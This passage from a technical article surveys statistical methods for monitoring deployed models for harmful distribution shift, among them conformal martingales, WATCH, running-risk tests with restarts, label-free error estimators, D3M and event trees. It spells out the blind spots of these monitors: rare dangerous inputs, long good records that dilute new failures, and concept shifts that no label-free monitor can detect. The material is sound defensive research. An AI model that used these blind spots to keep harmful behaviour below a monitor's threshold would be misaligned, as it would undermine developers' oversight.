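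With this bet, a single input can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, which happens when its p-value is close to zero. The wealth starts at 1, so it takes at least 12 inputs to trigger the alarm, however strange they are. A single prompt unlike anything in the reference data therefore has little effect.

A steeper bet can raise an alarm after a single input. One simulation in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) uses $h(p)=0.15\,p^{-0.85}$. Under this bet, a p-value of one in 10,000 multiplies the wealth by 377, enough for an immediate alarm if the wealth is still 1. But a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by only 0.27. After three such inputs the wealth would be about 0.02, and a p-value of one in 10,000 would then raise it to only about 7. Because the odds are fair, larger payoffs on rare inputs require larger losses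 on ordinary ones.

Some monitors give a looser guarantee, which sets a minimum for the average number of inputs before a false alarm. This suits teams that can investigate an alarm and restart the monitor. But if the guaranteed average is 20,000 inputs, a service that receives a million inputs a day could have about 50 false alarms daily. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas add that a long average doesn't rule out early false alarms, since a few very long runs can offset many short ones.

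### Adapting to mild shifts with WATCH

An ordinary martingale responds to any change that affects its score, harmful or not. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH not to raise an alarm when the change is a mild covariate shift, such as the extra young adults in their sepsis example. WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance from its nearest neighbours. The other scores each input together with its true outcome, for example by the gap between the predicted and actual outcomes, so it needs a label for every input.

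When the wealth of the input monitor passes a preset level, WATCH starts training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. The classifier's output gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become, which is the same ratio that importance weighting uses. The main monitor then computes a weighted p-value:

$$p_t^{w} = \sum_i w_i \left[\mathbf{1}\{v_i > v_t\} + u_t\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i = v_t\}\right]$$

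The weights $w_i$ are proportional to the estimated ratio and sum to 1. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If patients in their twenties become three times as common, each earlier patient of that age counts three times as much. If the estimated ratio is right and the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes, the weighted p-values are again evenly spread, and the main monitor's wealth tends not to grow.

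Comparing the two monitors gives a diagnosis.

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No shift detected |
| Detects a shift | Quiet | Mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Detects a shift | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

This diagnosis can be wrong. If the inputs and the right answers change together, both monitors will respond, and WATCH will report an extreme covariate shift. It will report the same if the classifier merely estimates the ratio badly.

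Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tables of data (medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors) and on corrupted versions of two standard image collections. In one test on the medical data, they introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 inputs. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction ranges still contained the true answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. WATCH raised no alarm and also narrowed the prediction ranges. With photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when up to 60% of the images had mild or moderate brightness changes, but did when 70% had severe ones.

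They then introduced concept shifts and measured the average number of inputs between the shift and the alarm over 200 runs. The main competitor was a sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often the prediction range misses the true answer. All methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
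| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast as tracking the miss rate, but no faster than an ordinary martingale. Its benefit over the martingale is that it raises fewer needless alarms. Its speed advantage over tracking the miss rate shrank when the methods guaranteed only an average of 20,000 inputs before a false alarm. On the bicycle data the advantage disappeared, with delays of 156 inputs for WATCH and 154 for the other method. The experiments used fairly small neural networks and supplied the true answer after every prediction. Prinster and colleagues leave large general-purpose models and AI agents to future work.

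The first four versions of the paper also wrongly claimed that weighted p-values are independent under any distribution if the weights are right. While preparing the fifth version, the authors used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, which led them to a gap in the proof. They now give a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is uniformly distributed but the third depends on the second.

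The corrected theorem adds an assumption called bag sufficiency. Under this assumption, each new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. This holds for the kind of covariate shift that WATCH tests for, so the correction doesn't affect the experiments. The correction would matter for broader uses of weighted martingales, such as monitoring successive messages in a conversation. Those messages break the assumption because a reply usually depends more on the latest message than on earlier ones.

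### Comparing new inputs with a fixed reference sample

Ordinary martingales rank each new input against a pool of earlier ones, then add it to the pool. After a shift, the pool fills with shifted inputs, so later ones no longer look unusual. Suppose the pool starts with 1,000 reference scores and every input after the shift scores higher than all of them. The first new p-value is nearly zero. After 1,000 shifted inputs, half the pool is new, and p-values average 0.25. After 9,000, they average 0.45, and the bet with $e=-1$ gains only about 5% per input.

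In the worst case, the shift comes before monitoring starts and the pool contains no older data. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that the p-values are then evenly spread, so the martingale cannot detect the shift, even if it is harmful. When they introduced the shift soon after monitoring began, the martingale detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs, although the shift cut accuracy by more than 10%.

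In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) keep the reference sample fixed, which prevents the contamination. But if the reference scores happen to be a little low, every later input will look slightly strange, and a bettor can profit from that accident indefinitely. They found that fixing the reference sample without changing the betting raises too many false alarms, especially when the sample is small.

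Their solution is to charge a fee for each bet. Leaving out a scaling constant, the betting function becomes

$$b(p) = 1 + e\,(p - 0.5) - |e|\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the reference sample. The fee $\epsilon$ covers the sampling error in the reference scores, except with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$ it is 0.122 for 100 reference inputs and 0.039 for 1,000, so the average p-value must move at least that far from 0.5 before the bettor can expect to profit. On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the method beat the ordinary martingale only with about 500 or more reference images.

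The error probability $\delta$ also weakens the guarantee, because the limit on false alarms can fail for some reference samples, with probability up to $\delta$. Shaer and colleagues used a 5% limit and $\delta=0.1$, so the overall chance of a false alarm could be as high as 14.5%, although the rates in experiments were much lower.

**Long quiet periods.** Martingales of both kinds lose wealth while the traffic stays the same. With $e=-1$, wealth typically shrinks by about 4.4% per input. After 100 ordinary inputs it is around 0.01, and raising an alarm then takes 25 p-values of 0.05, instead of 13 at the start. After a million ordinary inputs, it would take about 120,000. Better betting strategies make smaller bets when there is no evidence of a change, but Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the delay of a standard conformal martingale still grows in proportion to the time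 before the change.

Two papers from autumn 2026 overcome this problem by continually starting new bettors. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, with a well-learned score, their version can approach the shortest possible delay, which is roughly $\ln T / D$ inputs when the change comes after $T$ inputs. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easy it is to tell the new distribution from the old. If scores follow a bell curve and their mean rises by 1.2 standard deviations, $D$ is 0.72, and a change after a million inputs takes about 19 more inputs to detect.

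*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) presents the other version, which builds on the fixed reference sample. Shaer and colleagues' method requires the user to choose several settings, including a warm-up period and a size below which it cancels bets. The best choices depend on when the shift will come, which nobody knows. Liu and colleagues remove these settings by dividing the initial wealth among an endless series of bettors, one of which starts at each input. Each bettor holds its share in cash until its turn, so the one that starts just after the shift still has its full share to bet.

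The drawback is that bettors who start late get very small shares. A bettor who starts after a million inputs receives about 3.6 billionths of the initial wealth and must multiply it by 28 billion to reach 100. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes only 65 inputs at a factor of 1.45 per input. In general, the delay grows with the logarithm of the quiet period. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better while also limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

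In their experiments, the new method's advantage also depended on when the shift came. With 1,000 reference images from ImageNet-C and 8,000 clean images before the corruption, the new method's median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the method of Shaer and colleagues. In a simulation where scores rose by one standard deviation, the older method's median delay grew from 24 inputs for an immediate shift to 216 for a shift after 4,000 inputs. The new method had little or no advantage when the shift came at the start.

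**Small reference samples.** Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the fee by calculating the exact odds for a reused reference sample. The $n$ reference scores divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next score falls in gap $j$ is

$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}$$

where $N_j$ is the number of earlier new scores in that gap and $t$ counts the new inputs, including the next one. A gap that has already received many scores was probably wide to begin with, so the odds adjust and the bettor can't exploit an accident of sampling. The usual limit on false alarms then holds exactly, averaged over possible reference samples.

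The improvement is largest when reference data are scarce. On corrupted images, with 30 reference images, Kuang and Xia's method detected 80% of shifts within 23 inputs, whereas Shaer and colleagues' method needed 3,757. With 50 reference images, the two methods needed 20 and 94 inputs. Kuang and Xia don't use restarts, and their theoretical bound on the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the quiet period when that period is long.

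### Adjusting predictions instead of raising an alarm

If the developer soon learns the right answer to each input, the system can correct itself as it runs. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for models that give a set or range of possible answers. The range should contain the right answer at some target rate, say 90%. The method sets its width from past errors, using a working error level $\alpha_t$ that it updates after every input:

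$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider range. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

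The long-run error rate approaches the target whatever happens to the data. Write $R_T$ for the share of misses among the first $T$ inputs, and $m$ for the larger of $\alpha_1$ and $1-\alpha_1$. Then

$$|R_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{m}{\gamma}\right)$$

The proof doesn't assume exchangeability or any limit on how the data shift. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the range expands to include every possible answer, so the next input can't be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. The method can therefore reach its target partly by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

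With the settings above and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is $181/T$. After 10,000 inputs, it guarantees an error rate within about two percentage points of the target. Guaranteeing a rate within one in a million of the target would take 181 million labeled inputs. Gibbs and Candès assume that the correct label arrives after every prediction, and they leave delayed or batched labels as an open problem. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how past errors determine the range, but keeps the same update rule and its long-run guarantee.

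Errors can cluster even when the average error rate matches the target. In principle, a model could give 1,800 correct ranges in a row, which would raise $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 1 and make the ranges extremely narrow. If the data then changed, the model could miss about 220 times in a row before the ranges became wide enough. The error rate over the whole period would be 11%, close to the 10% target, even though almost every range after the change was wrong.

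Gibbs and Candès found a milder version of this in predictions of stock-market volatility. When they measured errors relative to the predicted volatility, the share of correct ranges in any two-year window stayed near 90%. When they used the raw errors, it swung much further from the target. The long-run guarantee is the same for both error measures, so a developer can't predict from the guarantee alone which system will fail during a crisis.

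### What a silent monitor proves

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection. For example, a bettor who always chooses $e=0$ satisfies the inequality but never detects anything. Whether a monitor will detect a shift depends on the score, the bet and the shift itself.

The score has to change when the inputs do. A monitor that scores prompts by topic can't detect a new jailbreak on a familiar topic. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing each input to a score can lose information about the change but can't add any. The ratio of an input's new probability to its old one loses none, but a developer would have to know this ratio or learn it from the traffic.

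The bet also has to suit the change. Bets like $1+e(p-0.5)$ work when the average p-value moves. If scores spread out equally in both directions, the average stays at 0.5 and these bets gain nothing on average. Kuang and Xia simulated bell-curve scores whose standard deviation rose by half. After 1,000 inputs, all three methods that bet on the average, including that of Shaer and colleagues, had detected almost none of the shifts. A bet on the p-value's distance from 0.5 detected nearly all of them. Splitting the wealth between the two bets worked almost as well, but the developer has to think of both bets beforehand.

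Rare inputs are especially hard to detect with a bet on the average. In the first section's example, a dangerous type of input rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Even if the score ranks this type above everything else and the reference sample is enormous, the average p-value falls only from 0.5 to 0.4995. With $e=-1$ the wealth keeps shrinking, and even with the best constant choice, about $-0.006$, the wealth takes around three million inputs to reach 100.

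A bettor who knew the two rates could instead multiply the wealth by 1,000 for each rare input and by about 0.999 for any other input. If the rate rose just as monitoring began, the first rare input would raise the alarm about 90% of the time, typically within about the first thousand inputs. But to make that bet, the developer has to know which type of input to look for.

Some shifts are too small to detect reliably with a given reference sample, however long the monitor runs. With enough live traffic, the developer can learn the new distribution in full, but the reference sample still limits what they know about the old one. Kuang and Xia calculate the maximum chance of detection for bell-curve scores whose mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 reference scores, any method that limits false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution has at most a 26% chance of ever detecting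 the shift. With 1,000 reference scores, the maximum is 94%.

A developer can find out how much the absence of an alarm shows by mixing a known shift into old traffic and measuring how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor catches 95% of such shifts within 10,000 inputs, then 10,000 inputs without an alarm are good evidence that no shift of that kind and size began with the first of them. They provide little evidence about smaller shifts or about kinds the developer didn't test.

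## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Ordinary test martingales can't reliably tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, even when they score inputs by the model's errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier that makes more mistakes on one of two categories, so its error rate rises as that category becomes more common. A gradual increase in the category's share from 10% to 45% of inputs did no significant harm, but a gradual increase from 50% to 85% did. Martingales with error-based scores behaved much the same in both cases, because they measure change since monitoring began and have no threshold for how many errors are acceptable.

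If someone labels the model's outputs as they arrive, the developer can track the failure rate itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas built a sequential test that does this.

### Tracking the running risk

Let $R_0$ be the model's risk before deployment, which is its expected loss on the original inputs. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the risk is the failure rate. After deployment, the expected loss $r_i$ may differ from one input to the next, so the test tracks the **running risk**, the average expected loss over all inputs since monitoring began:

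$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i$$

With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \bar R_t \le R_0 + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad H_1:\ \bar R_t > R_0 + \varepsilon \ \text{ for some } t$$

Nobody knows $R_0$ or $\bar R_t$ exactly, so the test uses a bound on each. From $n$ labelled test inputs, the developer computes an upper bound $U$ on the old risk. The simplest version, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin to the observed failure rate $\hat R_0$:

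$$U = \hat R_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_0)}{2n}}$$

This bound is too low with probability at most $\delta_0$. For live traffic, the developer needs a **confidence sequence**, a series of confidence intervals that are all valid at once, however often one looks. Only the lower ends $L_t$ matter here. The probability that any of them ever exceeds the running risk is at most $\delta_1$. The monitor raises an alarm when

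$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

If no harmful shift has occurred, an alarm can be raised only if $U$ is too low or some $L_t$ is too high. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_0+\delta_1$. The proof requires independent inputs and a loss with a known maximum, but no assumption about the kind of shift.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against every candidate failure rate $m$ at once. If $Z_i$ is the loss on input $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, the wealth is

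$$K_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i (Z_i - m)\bigr)$$

When the true rate is $m$ or lower, the bettor can't expect a profit, so large wealth is evidence that the true rate is higher. The lower bound $L_t$ is the smallest $m$ against which the wealth has not yet reached $1/\delta_1$. For example, suppose the true rate is 10% and the bettor wants to rule out 6%. The best constant bet is about 0.71, which multiplies the wealth by 1.67 after each failure and by 0.957 after each success. Over many inputs, the wealth compounds at about 1.2% per input.

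This construction assumes a constant failure rate. For traffic that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another bound, from *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), which remains valid when the quantity of interest varies over time.

They tested the method on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with added distortions, using a small neural network and a tolerance of ten percentage points. In 50 runs for each distortion, the only one that consistently triggered the alarm was moving the digit within the frame, which is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. A second experiment used a model that gives a set of possible labels for each photograph, designed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. In a simulation of gradual drift, the harder category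 grew from 25% to 85% of inputs in steps of ten points, and the test consistently detected the rise in risk.

Uncertainty about the old risk makes the test less sensitive than its tolerance suggests. In the simulations, estimating the old risk from 1,000 test inputs left a margin of error of about 2.5 points, even with tighter bounds than Hoeffding's. With a five-point tolerance added to that margin, the alarm could go off only when the lower bound on the running risk was about 7.5 points above the observed old rate.

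For rare failures, the developer can use a relative tolerance and raise an alarm when $L_t > (1+\varepsilon)U$. Setting $\varepsilon=1$ tests for a doubling, so the elevenfold rise in the first section's example would count as harmful. But uncertainty about the old rate can leave little margin. If a test of a million inputs had found one failure, the 95% upper bound on the old rate would be 4.7 per million. Doubling that gives 9.5, only just below the new rate of 11.

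### How a long record hides new failures

In a running average, a long period of good performance dilutes any later harm. Suppose a model handles a million inputs with a 5% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 10%. The tolerance is one point, so the running risk has to exceed 6%. After $n$ more inputs it is

$$\bar R = \frac{0.05\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.10\,n}{1{,}000{,}000 + n}$$

This passes 6% only when $n$ exceeds 250,000. By then the model has made 12,500 more errors than it would have made at the old rate, and the monitor still needs further inputs before the lower bound passes 6% too. In general, if the risk rises by $\Delta$ after $T$ inputs at the old rate, the running risk crosses the line after

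$$n = \frac{T\,\varepsilon}{\Delta - \varepsilon}$$

further inputs. The delay is proportional to the length of the good record.

A lower past error rate makes the delay even longer. If it had been 4% in live traffic, instead of the 5% found in testing, the running risk would take 500,000 inputs to cross the threshold. A temporary problem might never push the running risk that high. If the 10% error rate lasted for 200,000 inputs and then returned to 5%, the running risk would peak at 5.8%.

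The test works as designed in all these cases, because its null hypothesis is about the average and the average stays acceptable. To find out whether the model is now failing more often, a developer has to test a different hypothesis.

### Restarting the test

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that Gary Lorden proposed in 1971. The monitor starts a new test at every input, keeps all the tests running, and raises an alarm when any one of them does. The test that starts just after the change includes none of the earlier successes.

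In the example, suppose that the developer knows the old rate was exactly 5%, and that each test has a one-in-a-million chance of ever raising a false alarm, so its bettor must reach a wealth of a million. At a growth rate of 1.2% per input, this takes about 1,200 inputs, compared with more than 250,000 for the running average. A real bettor would need somewhat more inputs, because nobody knows in advance that the new rate will be 10%.

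With so many tests, one will eventually raise a false alarm by chance, so restarting guarantees only a minimum average time before the first false alarm, here a million inputs.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) takes a related approach that doesn't require the old rate in advance. At each step, the monitor computes one confidence sequence forward from the first input and another backward from the newest. If nothing has changed, both should contain the same true rate, so they should overlap. After a change, the backward intervals move toward the new rate while the forward ones still reflect the old one. The monitor raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. To detect only harmful shifts, it compares upper bounds from the forward sequence with lower bounds from the backward one.

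The expected delay of this method provably does not keep growing with the length of the record. With a forward sequence alone, the delay on a long record grows roughly as the square root of the record's length, even with no tolerance. With this method, halving the rise in risk makes the expected delay about four times as long. In one simulated run, the mean of normally distributed data rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later.

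Running a confidence sequence backward usually requires independent observations, but messages within one conversation are not independent. A follow-up paper, *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023), removes this restriction by starting a new forward sequence at every input. The monitor raises an alarm when no single value lies inside all the intervals. This empty overlap is useful for detecting change, but *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* describes it as a nuisance when estimating a fixed quantity, because a very narrow interval can suddenly become empty.

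The follow-up paper also shows how to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The sequence that starts at input $n$ gets an error probability of $6\alpha/(\pi^2n^2)$, and these probabilities add up to $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, a sequence that starts after a million inputs has an error probability of about 3 in 100 trillion. In the example above, detection would then take about 2,600 inputs instead of 1,200. The delay again grows only logarithmically with the length of the record.

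### Predicting errors instead of labelling them

All these tests need labels, which often arrive late. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training a second model, called an error estimator, to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task because the estimator only has to recognize the groups of inputs that the first model handles badly.

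Putting the estimated errors directly into the running-risk test works poorly when the estimates are rough. Amoukou and colleagues use the estimates only to separate large errors from small ones. On labelled data, they choose a level $q$ above which an error counts as large, and a threshold above which the estimator flags an input. They try many pairs of values and keep the pair that catches the most large errors while no more than about 20% of flags are false.

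In use, the monitor tracks the share of inputs that the estimator flags. Let $S$ mean that it flags an input, and let $E$ be the true error. Then

$$P(E>q)\ \ge\ P(S,\,E>q)\ =\ P(S)-P(S,\,E\le q)\ \ge\ P(S)-P_0(S,\,E\le q)$$

where $P_0$ refers to the old labelled data. The final inequality is an assumption. Without labels, nobody can measure the share of live inputs that the estimator flags wrongly, so the method uses the old share and assumes that the average since monitoring began is no higher.

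Suppose that 12% of old inputs had large errors and that the estimator flagged 10% of inputs, eight points of them correctly and two wrongly. If it now flags 18%, the formula implies that at least 16% of inputs have large errors, above the original 12%. But if the extra flags come from a new group of inputs that look difficult and that the model handles well, wrong flags have risen from two points to ten, and the alarm is false because the share of large errors may still be 12%.

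Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption in experiments where they had the true labels. It held about half the time. In most of the other cases, the share of false flags rose by less than one percentage point. A rise that small has little effect on a monitor meant to detect changes of several points, but it would hide a change in a failure rate of one in a million.

Comparing the 16% with the old 12% misses many shifts, because the 12% includes errors that the estimator fails to flag and the 16% does not. The main experiments therefore compare the 16% with the 8% of old inputs that the estimator correctly flagged as errors. This comparison is more sensitive, but its guarantee covers only the errors that the estimator catches. If the estimator began to catch a larger share of errors, the alarm could go off without any rise in the error rate.

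To test the method, the researchers created more than 7,000 shifts in four tabular datasets, covering house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed certain kinds of examples from the training data and gradually reintroduced them in the deployment data. The error estimators were weak, explaining only 10–26% of the variation in errors, but the method still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the researchers used the estimated errors directly, they detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of alarms were false. These figures count a shift as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm with the true errors, so they measure how much detection worsens when estimates replace labels. They don't include harm that the test would miss even with labels.

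Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a classifier for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then applied it to other states and to later years. The method detected 48% of the shifts that increased the error, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A method that used the estimated errors directly detected 1% of those shifts.

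### Measuring disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data. They tend to agree on inputs similar to that data and disagree on others, so growing disagreement may mean that the deployed model has become less reliable. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring).

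They first train a classifier whose last layer gives a probability distribution over possible outputs. Sampling from this distribution is a cheap substitute for training many separate models. The developer then takes a batch of $m$ old inputs that were not used in training and draws $K$ alternative sets of predictions for it. If $\bar y_i$ is the deployed model's prediction for input $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the alternative prediction in set $k$, the largest disagreement rate is

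$$\phi = \max_{k}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\}$$

Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal. Once deployed, the monitor computes $\phi$ for each batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if $\phi$ is higher than in, say, 90% of the old batches. The method needs no labels, and the developer doesn't have to keep the training data, which may contain private medical records.

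Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts they knew were harmful. The table gives the share of batches of 50 inputs that triggered an alarm, with false alarms limited to 10% when nothing had changed. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and trains new models for every batch.

| Shift | D3M | Detectron | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 69% | 82% | 66% |
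| A newly collected set of ordinary photographs | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 99% | 96% | 89% |

Disagreement worked far better than distance on the photographs, which looked much like the originals even though the model did worse on them. But D3M's results were unstable, with a standard deviation of 33 points in its detection rate across ten runs on the heart-disease data. The averages also include only the runs that kept false alarms below the limit, according to Nguyen and colleagues' project page.

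The most useful experiment compared harmless and harmful shifts in real hospital data, using models that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while distance-based monitors raised many. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed much older patients into the new data. Accuracy fell and every method detected the shift, so D3M's advantage on these data was that it raised fewer false alarms during the harmless shift.

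Disagreement between models can rise even when a shift is harmless. Amoukou and colleagues describe a perfect classifier whose inputs move into a new region where it is still right. Other models that fit the old data equally well may draw the boundary differently there, so they disagree more even though the classifier's error rate is still zero. In Amoukou and colleagues' own test on health data, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts in the largest batches, but 60% of its alarms were false. The error-estimator method detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

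The theory behind D3M has the same gap. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift "deteriorating" if it increases the deployed model's disagreement with some other model that fits the old data well, so their guarantee of few false alarms covers only shifts that don't increase this disagreement. A separate lemma, intended to link disagreement to actual errors, requires disagreement to rise by at least $2(\kappa+\epsilon)$. Here $\epsilon$ is a small error rate and $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. But disagreement between two fixed models can't rise by more than $\kappa$, a fact the proof itself uses. No actual shift can therefore meet the lemma's condition, and only the experiments provide evidence that D3M's alarms indicate harm.

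### Estimating accuracy from the share of shifted inputs

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate the model's current accuracy instead of issuing a yes-or-no alarm. They borrow the event tree from nuclear and aerospace engineering, a diagram that splits each situation into possible events and gives a probability for each branch. In the simplest tree, an input is either in-distribution or OOD, and the model is then either right or wrong. If $p$ is the share of inputs that are OOD,

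$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)\,A_{\text{ID}} + p\,A_{\text{OOD}}$$

The developer measures the two accuracies $A_{\text{ID}}$ and $A_{\text{OOD}}$ beforehand on labelled data, including a calibration set of shifted inputs. An OOD detector provides the estimate of $p$ during use. Because the detector makes mistakes, the share of inputs that it flags, $s$, has to be corrected:

$$p = \frac{s - a}{d - a}$$

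Here $d$ is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, and $a$ is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake.

Suppose that a model is right on 93% of familiar images and 25% of unfamiliar (OOD) ones, close to what the researchers measured on a large photograph collection, and that the detector flags 90% of OOD images and 10% of the others. If it flags 26% of recent images, the OOD share of those images is $p = (0.26-0.10)/(0.90-0.10) = 0.20$. The model's estimated accuracy on them is $0.8\times0.93 + 0.2\times0.25$, or 79%, rather than the 93% expected from the original test.

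The researchers simulated different amounts of shift on five collections of images and compared this estimate with the original test accuracy. The estimates were usually within one to ten percentage points of the true value. They were often at least ten times as accurate as the original figure when shifts were common, but typically no better when shifts were rare. Most tests assumed that shifted images arrive in whole batches, and errors were much larger when batches mixed shifted and unshifted images.

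The method can also weigh failures by their cost. In a case study on detecting polyps (growths in the bowel), a missed polyp cost an extra $6,100. Once about 40% of images were shifted, using the model without an OOD detector became more expensive than having a clinician check every patient. With a detector that called in a clinician for flagged images, the model remained the less expensive option until around 90% of images were shifted.

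The estimate depends on how well the calibration data matches the live traffic. On the polyp images, the model was right 90% of the time on familiar data, 71% on one outside collection and 33% on another. If half the traffic was familiar and half came from the harder collection, but the developer had calibrated on the easier one, the tree would give an accuracy of about 81% when the true accuracy was about 62%.

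Rare shifts are also hard to measure this way. In the photograph example, suppose nothing has shifted but the detector flags 11% of familiar images instead of 10%. The correction turns that one-point difference into an apparent OOD share of 1.25%, and the estimated accuracy falls by almost a percentage point. That error is thousands of times larger than a failure rate of one in a million.

### A change that no input reveals

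These label-free methods all assume that a relation measured before the shift still holds after it. The error estimator relies on the relation between an input and the size of the model's error, D3M relies on the relation between disagreement and error, and the event tree relies on the accuracy within each branch.

Covariate shift alone can break these relations. In D3M, for example, all the alternative predictions come from the same internal features and differ only in the last layer, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their variety. If those features do not capture something that matters for a new group of patients, the alternatives may all give the same wrong answer.

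Concept shift, a change in which answer is correct for a given input, can raise a model's error rate even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a customs office uses a classifier to decide which shipments need an export licence. The classifier is wrong on 5% of declarations, but it is always right about one type of battery, which makes up 10% of declarations and needs no licence. The government then changes the law so that these batteries do need a licence. Traders send the same declarations as before and the classifier gives the same answers, but it is now wrong about all of these batteries, so its error rate rises to 15%.

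| Monitor | Before the new law | After the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Input martingale or OOD detector | Normal scores | Same scores |
| Error estimator | Flags 6% of declarations | Flags 6% of declarations |
| D3M | Normal disagreement | Same disagreement |
| Event tree | 95% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
| Restarted running-risk test, with labels | No alarm | Alarm after roughly 270 declarations |

The last row uses the same settings as the earlier example, with an old rate of 5%, a tolerance of one percentage point and a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm in each test.

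The error estimator's assumption about false flags still holds here, because declarations it wrongly flagged before may now be real errors, which can only make false flags rarer. The method therefore keeps its guarantee against false alarms, but it misses a tripling of the error rate.

A better label-free method would not help, because any such method uses only the inputs and the model's responses to them. If neither has changed, it raises an alarm with the same probability as if the law had stayed the same. A monitor with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has at most a 5% chance of detecting the new law.

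Labels reveal the change only if they are up to date. An official who applied the old law, or a grader model trained before it changed, would mark wrong answers as correct. Up-to-date labels are expensive, but a monitor may not need one for every input. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of true labels with many predicted ones and still limits false alarms.

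## Estimating a failure rate from sampled human review

People who label a random sample of live traffic can measure the failure rate under any kind of shift, including a change in the law that no input reveals. The simplest design is a uniform random sample, which gives every conversation the same chance of review. If reviewers read $n$ conversations and find $k$ failures, the estimated failure rate is $k/n$. Write $\theta$ for the true rate. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's chance error, is

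$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

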